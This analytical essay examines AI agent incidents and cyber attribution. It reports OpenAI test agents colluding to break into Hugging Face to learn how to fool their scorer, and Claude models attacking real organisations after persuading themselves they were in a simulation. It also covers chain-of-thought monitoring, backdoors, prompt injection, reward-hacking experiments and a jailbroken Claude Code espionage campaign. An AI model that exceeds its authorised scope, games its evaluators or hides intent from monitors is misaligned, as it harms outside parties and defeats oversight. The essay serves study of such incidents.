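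Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. The messages and transcripts themselves, along with Hugging Face's own records, clearly show that the agents attacked Hugging Face. The estimate that about 700 of them took part comes from Sol's search of the transcripts. It could be off by a fair amount, but that wouldn't change who the culprit was. Claims about what the agents were trying to achieve rely more on reading long passages, where a credulous reader would introduce more error.

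### Was the investigation independent?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, who told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July, probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body with the power to compel evidence.

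The investigation also did not meet METR's own standard. METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and the questions agreed for their investigation didn't cover training.

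OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into the company in September, complained that it had "redacted many important details" about the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they acknowledge. Both statements can be true, because the acknowledged redactions include some details of how the model was trained. Those details matter little for identifying who attacked Hugging Face but a good deal for explaining why.

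OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim passages from the chains of thought, so the report paraphrases others. Readers must trust the investigators' wording of these, and in places the investigators were unsure what a passage meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, which makes it less useful here.

The strongest objection is that the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to get access again. They admit in a footnote that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

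In their defence, the investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they complained of gaps, which suggests it wanted more than a quick endorsement. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help. In a reply preserved by The Code/X Archive, one of them wrote that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AIs they used, and that they had managed to map out the overall story and get a fairly good aggregate picture of the agents' reasoning on some important points.

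The investigators seem to have interpreted the records independently, but not to have chosen independently which records and questions to examine. Their report is good evidence that OpenAI's models carried out the attack and cooperated in doing so, findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome. It provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI was negligent. Hawley accuses the company of letting the tests continue although it knew the agents were misbehaving, but the investigation didn't establish when OpenAI found out.

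OpenAI's other arrangements with outside reviewers have had similar limits. After the separate review of its monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. In November OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees some of them may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as is the New York Times.)

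### Is the chain of thought honest?

The chain of thought is the record most likely to show why an agent acted, so investigators need to know how often it leaves out the real reason. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

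This makes an admission much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model that didn't use the hint would still claim to have used it 1% of the time (an invented figure). If Claude mentioned using the hint, that would favour its having done so by 25 to 1. Silence would favour the opposite by only about 1.3 to 1, because Claude usually kept silent even when it had used the hint. On these numbers, an investigator who finds no hostile plan in a chain of thought has learned very little about whether there was one.

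A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without working anything out, but it can hardly plan a break-in of many steps without writing some of the plan down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tested this idea with hints that were difficult to exploit. When the models had to reason to use a hint, they almost always mentioned it. The 25% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for complicated attacks, but it may be about right for small decisions, such as whether to open a file the agent has no permission to read.

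Researchers at OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning helps detect misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of certain systematic cheats when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it often kept cheating and stopped writing about it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) also found that reasoning was much more revealing than actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

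The agents of July 2026 were quite open in their reasoning. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, mainly to deceive the test's automated scorer. A search found no agents planning to disguise their chain of thought. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it, which may be why it was so informative. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might be less open.

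A chain of thought can also mislead without hiding anything. For instance, the Claude models that reached real organisations' systems had written that they were in a simulation. An investigator could accept that this belief guided the models and still ask why they adopted it so readily.

Results for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI has stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor. Investigators of an incident involving Astra should therefore give less weight to a harmless-looking chain of thought as evidence of innocence, and more to tool logs and records on machines the agent couldn't reach.

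## Was the AI following someone's instructions or acting on its own?

Suppose a hospital's logs are complete and genuine, and show that its AI agent copied 4,000 patients' records to an outside address. Investigators still have to find out whether anyone intended this. An employee may have ordered it. A manager may have given the agent a careless goal, such as getting a second opinion on every patient by Friday, without saying what was off limits. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in a referral letter that the agent read (prompt injection). Someone may have trained the model months earlier to send records away whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. Or the agent may have had a harmless task with clear limits and chosen a harmful way to do it.

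In three of these cases, a different person wanted the records sent out: the employee, the author of the letter, or whoever tampered with the training. Even the employee may have left most of the decisions to the agent. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to Chinese state hackers, for instance, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the hacking.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Another way to account for that evidence |
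|---|---|---|
| Explicit order | The operator's prompt contains the order, and the agent did what it asked | Someone else was using the operator's account |
| Careless goal | The prompt sets a target without limits, and the agent behaves once someone adds them | The operator left the limits out on purpose, to be able to deny wanting the harm |
| Prompt injection | The agent changes course after reading a document with hidden instructions | The operator planted the document as an excuse, or the agent was going to do it anyway |
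| Planted behaviour | The model misbehaves only when it reads a rare phrase, whoever is running it | Innocent training data happened to link the phrase with the behaviour |
| Harmful means the agent chose | The task was harmless, and the agent noted that it was breaking the rules and carried on | An instruction reached it by a route that the logs don't cover |

Planted behaviour is the easiest of these to miss. An investigator who tests the model without the trigger phrase will see no misbehaviour, so good test results are weak evidence that nothing was planted. But the phrase should still be somewhere in the text the agent read during the incident. Investigators can give the model that text again, removing a piece at a time, and see when the copying stops. Even if this finds the phrase, they would need the training data and the developer's records to learn who planted the behaviour.

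### Sorting the causes of one incident

The framework of Ezell and colleagues makes it harder for investigators to stop at the first cause they find. They based it on methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. In the framework, system and contextual factors contribute to the agent's cognitive error (in observing, understanding, deciding or acting), which is the last step before the harm. Investigators need the developer's change logs to study the system, and the user's prompt and the state of the tools to study the context. The model's written reasoning can help them study all three.

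The framework fits one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret piece of text. The model found the company's setup instructions for new staff, which told them to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name so that the company's computers would install it. But it published the package on PyPI, the real public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company. The package sent that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

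The contextual factors are fairly clear. The prompt described the model's environment as a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. But a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, had left internet access on. One system factor is that Anthropic was running the model without the filters that block hacking in its released products. Another possible factor is the model's training, which may have made it too persistent.

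The cognitive error is harder to classify. The model noticed signs that it was online, and early on it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections (they were genuine) and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. If it really believed this, it misunderstood its situation, and a person who had been told the same falsehood might have done so too. If it would have published the package even knowing it was online, it made a bad decision. The framework has names for both errors, but the investigator needs experiments to tell which one occurred.

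It also isn't designed to find a culprit. It counts both a thief's hidden instruction and a confusing web page as problems with the agent's information. That grouping makes sense for preventing the next incident, but it doesn't help investigators decide whether there is a culprit to look for.

### Running the incident again

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed a way to study a model's propensities, or what it tends to do across many situations, after an incident. According to The Decoder, investigators would reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

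Under the rest of the proposal, investigators would search the training data for similar misconduct and try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded it. To check more thoroughly, they could retrain the model without some of the data. METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months. It had some reason to suspect a wider pattern, because in May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

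Rerunning an incident is most useful when investigators change one thing at a time. For example, they could give the hospital's agent the same task 100 times with the suspicious referral letter and 100 times with a clean copy. If it copied the records in 60 runs with the hidden instruction and in one without it, the letter would very probably be a cause. If the numbers were 60 and 55, the letter would explain little, even though somebody really had tried to hijack the agent. (These numbers are invented.)

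### Did Claude know that its targets were real?

Experiments of this kind led Anthropic to change its account of its own incidents. In July it had said that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September its staff had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, edited the evidence they saw, and watched what they did next. Anthropic conceded that month that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

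Mythos 5 did worst. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so a model that wasn't working on the task could interpret the evidence correctly. In several places, the original had written that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

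It's still too strong to say that Mythos 5 knew it wasn't in a simulation. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that it was less sure than it claimed to be. But the experiments are fairly good evidence that its belief in a simulation, sincere or not, wasn't what kept the attack going.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. The model correctly worked out that it had reached the real company, but it assumed that this company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A careless goal therefore explains a good deal of what Opus 4.7 did, but much less of what Mythos 5 did.

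An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it realised its mistake and stopped. In July Anthropic took some comfort from this, because the newest of the three models had behaved best. But when the researchers restarted that model from earlier in its transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the one time it stopped is weak evidence of a good disposition.

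In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also built simulated copies of the Mythos 5 exercise. In these, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it's hard to know how worrying their 30% is.

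The search for a cause in training was less conclusive, and Anthropic found no single root cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Before that training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Bad exercises can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, and Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the incidents. But it later found that biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which counts somewhat against the idea that the exercises directly taught the model to reason this way.

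The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the model believing false information from its environment. This is much closer to Anthropic's July account than to its September account, which the article was reporting. The September account is less flattering to Anthropic and therefore more believable, although the company designed the experiments and graded the results itself. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its reading of that case.

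METR is supposed to provide the independent check. It agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. It doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about how the company uses AI to speed up its research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

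### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clearer orders than Claude did. According to Wijk and colleagues, each one had a program to break into and a specified weakness to use, and its instructions said that it would fail if it used any other method. Nothing in their findings suggests that a person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. However, a flaw in the test, ExploitGym, made many of the tasks impossible. Its creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

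To prove that it had broken in, an agent had to submit a secret text called a flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted them and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, so they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how to fool it.

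The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that most had several motives, with 97 interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Nobody had time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they suggest that the usual description of the attack as a theft of exam answers, which The Decoder also gave in July, is only partly right.

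Many of the agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked machine because it considered the email social engineering. Between three and six agents thought about alerting a human, but none did.

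In this case, the agents directed one another. A coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt, which a simple wish for a high score wouldn't explain. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

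An investigator who had only one of these transcripts might reasonably conclude that the agent was following orders, or that someone had hijacked it with instructions in material it read. This might be correct for that one agent, but the investigator would have to trace the instructions back to the other agents to discover that no person had given them.

### Did the agents choose the attack or did OpenAI cause it?

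The agents arguably chose the attack, because they understood their limit and went past it. The few that declined had similar instructions, so nothing in the situation forced the others to continue. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. This may help with a model like Opus 4.7, but the Hugging Face agents already had a limit phrased as an instruction, and they put great effort into getting around it.

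OpenAI's decisions support the view that people caused the attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, let some run for days, and gave many of them tasks they couldn't complete. Most of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have blocked many steps of the attack, but didn't test this.

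These accounts are compatible, and much of the dispute between them is about facts, such as whether agents with solvable tasks would have attacked Hugging Face, whether the attack would have happened with the filters on or if the agents had not found each other, and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. METR's proposal was meant to answer questions like these, but the investigation at OpenAI did not have enough scope or enough access to the main model to do so.

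The published numbers suggest that an impossible task was far from enough to draw an agent into the attack. If 30% of the agents had one, that would be at least several thousand agents, but only about 1,200 reached the message board. Finding the board seems to have mattered more, since nearly every agent on it joined the attack. This isn't conclusive, because the agents that found the board may have been the most persistent ones to begin with. Rerunning the test with each agent truly isolated would help separate the effect of the board from the effect of persistence.

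No experiment can settle how much blame OpenAI deserves. If reruns showed that the model attacks outsiders under almost any conditions, some people would blame the model's disposition, while others would blame OpenAI more than before for building such a model and running it with a way to reach the internet. If the model attacked only when given impossible tasks, OpenAI could point to the flaw in ExploitGym, and its critics could reply that it should have checked whether the tasks were solvable. Even if both sides accepted every fact about the agents, they could still disagree about what precautions a developer owes to others.

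It seems right to call the attack autonomous, because the agents chose it and no person asked for it. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as an owner who left the gate open isn't excused because the dog chose to bite.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

OpenAI and Anthropic knew what they had told their agents. But when an OpenClaw agent published a post attacking a volunteer in February 2026, nobody could say what instructions it had been given. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution. The agent's post accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

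The post fit almost every explanation. The operator might have ordered it, or might have given the agent a combative personality and left it unsupervised. The agent might have attacked Shambaugh without encouragement. A person might even have written the post and let the agent take the blame.

The operator came forward later that month, still anonymously, and said they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. They released the agent's standing instructions, which were to have strong opinions and not back down. If this is all true, the case is closest to one in which the operator set a careless goal.

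The operator's denial is very weak evidence, because someone who had ordered the post would probably deny it too. The instructions are somewhat better evidence, since they don't make the operator look good. But the operator could have edited them before releasing them, and someone who writes such instructions may also be someone who would order such a post. Lemieux and Abouzeid were therefore right to keep their confidence in the agent's autonomy low even after the operator had spoken.

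Someone could test the story by giving the same model the same instructions and the same rejection a hundred times. If it attacked the maintainer in 30 of those runs, investigators wouldn't need to assume that anyone had ordered the attack. If it never did, an order would be much more likely. To find out what happened in February, investigators would still need the messages between the operator and the agent, which only the operator, and perhaps the company whose model the agent was using, ever had.

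## How is a state shown to be behind an attack?

Almost nobody but the Matplotlib agent's operator ever had the messages containing the agent's instructions. A government that orders a cyberattack guards its orders much more carefully, so investigators have usually had to identify the culprit without seeing them. Even so, Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have found the culprits behind much of the significant cyber activity, and that states have become better at this, though the work remains tedious.

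### From technical traces to a government

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what they did inside. On the operational level, investigators ask how much preparation the attack took, whether it belongs to a longer campaign, and who could have carried it out. On the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and what that party wanted.

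Suppose the hospital lost its records during a border dispute. The technical evidence is that a false invoice emailed to a clerk installed a program controlled from a rented server. The operational evidence is that the same server had controlled programs inside two defence companies that spring. The strategic question is whether the neighbouring government ordered the attack, which investigators cannot determine from the program's code.

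Confidence therefore tends to fall from one level to the next. In an invented example, investigators are 95% sure which group rented the server. Assuming that is right, they are 85% sure that the group works for the neighbour's army, and assuming both are right, they are 75% sure that the army ordered this attack. Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 61% that the army ordered it through this group, so a minister who hears only the 95% figure will be far too confident that the army was responsible.

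Rid and Buchanan would probably dislike this arithmetic. They regard attribution as partly an art and warn that mathematical models of cybersecurity can hide a lack of insight behind exaggerated precision. That criticism is fair if anyone treats the 75% as a measurement. But the calculation shows which judgement could most improve the result, in this case the least technical one.

They recommend the graded terms that intelligence analysts use to say how sure they are. British officials use "almost certain" for probabilities of about 95% or more. American agencies use "high confidence" to describe the quality of their sources and reasoning, not a probability. With either phrase, it matters whether the speaker means the group that broke in or the people who gave the order, because an agency may be almost certain of the first and much less sure of the second.

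### Evidence that malware can't supply

Intelligence officers use the word "aperture" for the range of sources an investigation can draw on. Rid and Buchanan think a wide aperture matters most at the strategic level, because malicious code rarely reveals a motive. Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military, energy and space agencies that came to light in 1998. The digital evidence was not enough, so investigators added intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old aerial and satellite pictures of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

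Investigators can learn as much from a hacker's mistakes as from spies. In 2014 a researcher at CrowdStrike was tracking a hacker who called himself "cpyy". Registration records connected that name to a man called Chen Ping, who had an online photo album with a folder named "office". The researcher worked out from the military hats and buildings in the pictures that the office was the Shanghai headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. This link between a person and an organisation is stronger evidence than similar code, but it doesn't by itself show that Chen's superiors ordered a particular intrusion. Rid and Buchanan report that other security companies were more sceptical about such research.

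Investigators can identify intruders by their servers, which intruders reuse because renting and configuring new ones is tedious. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and cited their use of the same domain name servers. They also described how the officers' system checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and was inactive at lunchtime, at night and on weekends. Working hours and the language settings left in a program are easy to fake, so they are best used to support a case that already rests on other evidence.

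An indictment names people and commits prosecutors to allegations they would have to prove if the accused ever came to court. Prosecutors can also use warrants to read email accounts that a security company can't open. But an indictment is still an accusation, and the 2014 indictment contained few forensic details. Rid and Buchanan found it less detailed than a report the company Mandiant had published on the same army unit 15 months earlier.

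### Solar Sunrise, an Iraqi attack from California

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of American military, government and university computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, called the break-ins the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen, and many officials suspected Iraq. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise because the intruders had got in through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system.

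On 25 February the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. In March, Israeli police arrested their 18-year-old mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum. The Californians pleaded guilty and got probation, and an Israeli court later convicted Tenenbaum.

Both clues pointing to Iraq would have looked the same with almost any intruder, because anyone who attacked the Pentagon that month did so during the military build-up, and anyone could route traffic through the Emirates. The crisis did make an Iraqi attack more likely than usual, but teenagers also tried to get into military computers when there was no crisis. The officials also expected Iraq to attack. Rid and Buchanan warn that such expectations lead investigators to interpret ambiguous evidence as confirming what they expect. In their invented example, Saudi officials find that local Shia activists hacked an oil company and assume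 that Iran sent them.

### Sony and the secret evidence

On 24 November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing the company's emails. Sony was about to release a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible. It said the malware shared code and encryption methods with earlier North Korean malware and contained internet addresses that known North Korean machines had contacted. It also said the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI added that it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources.

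Many outside experts were unconvinced. Hackers copy one another's code and use the same hijacked servers, so each published clue had another plausible explanation. One security company, Norse, suggested that a former employee had taken part. North Korea denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their connections, exposing addresses that only North Korea used, but outsiders couldn't check this either.

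The government seems to have had much better evidence than it published. Lin notes reports that investigators used instruments, placed in advance in systems an adversary might use, that recorded the activity as it happened. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years. Describing such access in December 2014 would have helped North Korea find and close it.

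The sceptics were therefore reasonable, though probably wrong. They had seen only the weak part of the evidence and had to decide whether to trust the FBI about the rest. The public got much more evidence in September 2018, when American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. An FBI affidavit of more than 170 pages connected accounts used in the Sony attack to ones that Park had used while working for a North Korean front company. Much of this came from search warrants for email and social media accounts, which prosecutors could describe without exposing a spying operation. The evidence that persuaded the public may therefore have been quite different from what had persuaded the president almost four years earlier.

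### Olympic Destroyer's forged clues

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Games' wireless network, website and ticketing. Within days, security companies had found resemblances to malware from North Korean and Chinese groups. One particularly good match was with Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for the Sony attack. It was in the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to record which tools built it. Few programmers think about this header, so the match looked like a trace left by accident.

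Kaspersky, a Russian security company, showed in March that someone had forged the header by copying it from an old Lazarus program. The header indicated that the program was built with tools released in 1998, but the program relied on features of a much newer version of those tools.

The forgery is good evidence that someone wanted investigators to blame North Korea. North Korea could have planted a bad forgery of its own header to look innocent, but that would have been a strange risk. The forgery doesn't identify the forger, and the case against Russia rested on other evidence. The Washington Post reported in late February that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, traced the infrastructure to earlier intrusions aimed at American election officials. Russia also had a motive,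 because the International Olympic Committee had barred its team from competing under its own flag after a doping scandal.

In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers with this attack and several others. On the same day, the British government said that the GRU had disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia denied the accusations. The attackers had faked a header that hardly anyone looks at, but they still left a trail through their servers. A false flag has to fit the operational and strategic evidence as well as the technical evidence, which is much harder than copying a few bytes.

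### NotPetya and the delay before naming Russia

On 27 June 2017, a program later known as NotPetya spread from a hijacked update to Ukrainian tax software and destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The program displayed a ransom demand, so the attack looked like a crime for profit. Within two days, researchers found that the "key" shown to victims was random, so the attackers could not have restored the files of anyone who paid. A criminal might make that mistake, but one who built such an effective program would probably have wanted a working way to collect money.

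Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on 1 July 2017. According to the Washington Post, the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November that the GRU was responsible. Britain and the United States said so publicly on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and several allies joined them. The October 2020 charges also covered the attack.

Governments thus took much longer to name the culprit publicly than to identify it, because they also had to decide what they could reveal and whom to consult. In December 2017 they already had an answer but had not made it public. Outsiders still can't safely assume that a silent government knows the culprit, because a government that didn't know would also be silent.

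No government has confessed to Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya or the attack on Sony, and no court has tried the people charged. The only guilty pleas came in Solar Sunrise, where a state was wrongly suspected. The later indictments make the other attributions very credible, but without a set of confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how often governments blame the wrong state.

### Anthropic's case against a Chinese group

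In November 2025 Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement about an operation that an AI model had largely carried out. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

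The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. From the speed, volume and pattern of Claude's requests, Anthropic estimates that it did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and developing an exploit for it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions in each intrusion.

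This is very good evidence that someone directed the agent. The evidence that China was behind the attack is much harder to assess. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but did not explain how it had identified the group. The report calls the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated, compares its scale to that of state campaigns, and suggests that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those features fit a state operation, but Anthropic doesn't say that it used them to identify the group.

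The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he wasn't familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Like the Matplotlib operator's denial, his response is very weak evidence of innocence, but he was right that the published report didn't include evidence for its accusation.

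Independent critics made the same complaint. A commentary in SC Media pointed out that the report gave neither the method nor the indicators behind the attribution, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* objects that Anthropic released no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, although government agencies had recently published such details about another Chinese campaign. Without such details, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them, and nobody could compare the group's servers with those of known Chinese groups. That comparison would have been especially useful because, according to CyberScoop, the group was previously unknown.

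Anthropic's position resembles the FBI's after the Sony attack. It had the group's accounts and prompts, which may contain excellent evidence that it can't publish without teaching attackers what to hide. But it also had its own interests, since being fooled by a government's spies is less embarrassing than being fooled by ordinary criminals, and Anthropic has campaigned for stricter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Those interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that Anthropic was wrong.

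Anthropic's wording has also varied. In December 2025, Graham (2025), who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored" on a witness form for a congressional hearing, meaning that the Chinese Communist Party was behind it. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) referred to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". The report uses "suspected" for other groups too, so the word may only be house style, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had become less sure.

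Rid and Buchanan could argue that very few governments were able to make Stuxnet, because it required so much rare knowledge and equipment. Outsiders have less basis for a similar argument that a state was behind GTG-1002, which relied mostly on free security tools. Anthropic's 2026 report weakens the argument further. In it, Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a skilled team.

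One of Anthropic's new cases closely resembles Solar Sunrise. A group it calls GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations, searched for unknown flaws in security products, and ran thirteen agents that collected public military and policy material of the sort a Chinese intelligence service would want. Anthropic traced the operators to Changsha, in Hunan province, China, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group also concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a service that spies on other countries. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't claim that the state ran it. The students may have been contractors or may have been building a portfolio.

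Anthropic gave outsiders more evidence in its case against GTG-20006. It says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links this group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, and one operator was a Russian speaker with a known nickname. Anthropic listed the group's malware and published indicators of compromise. In July 2026, Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel guests through their WiFi, so readers could compare the two companies' findings. This is much closer to the standard critics asked for in 2025, although the case still relies heavily on motive and language.

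### Instructions, direction or control

Identifying the people who carried out an attack isn't enough to make a state legally responsible for it. The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but courts often treat the main rules as existing law. Under Article 4, the official acts of soldiers and intelligence officers are acts of their state. Under Article 8, an attack by private hackers is an act of the state if they were "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state when they carried it out.

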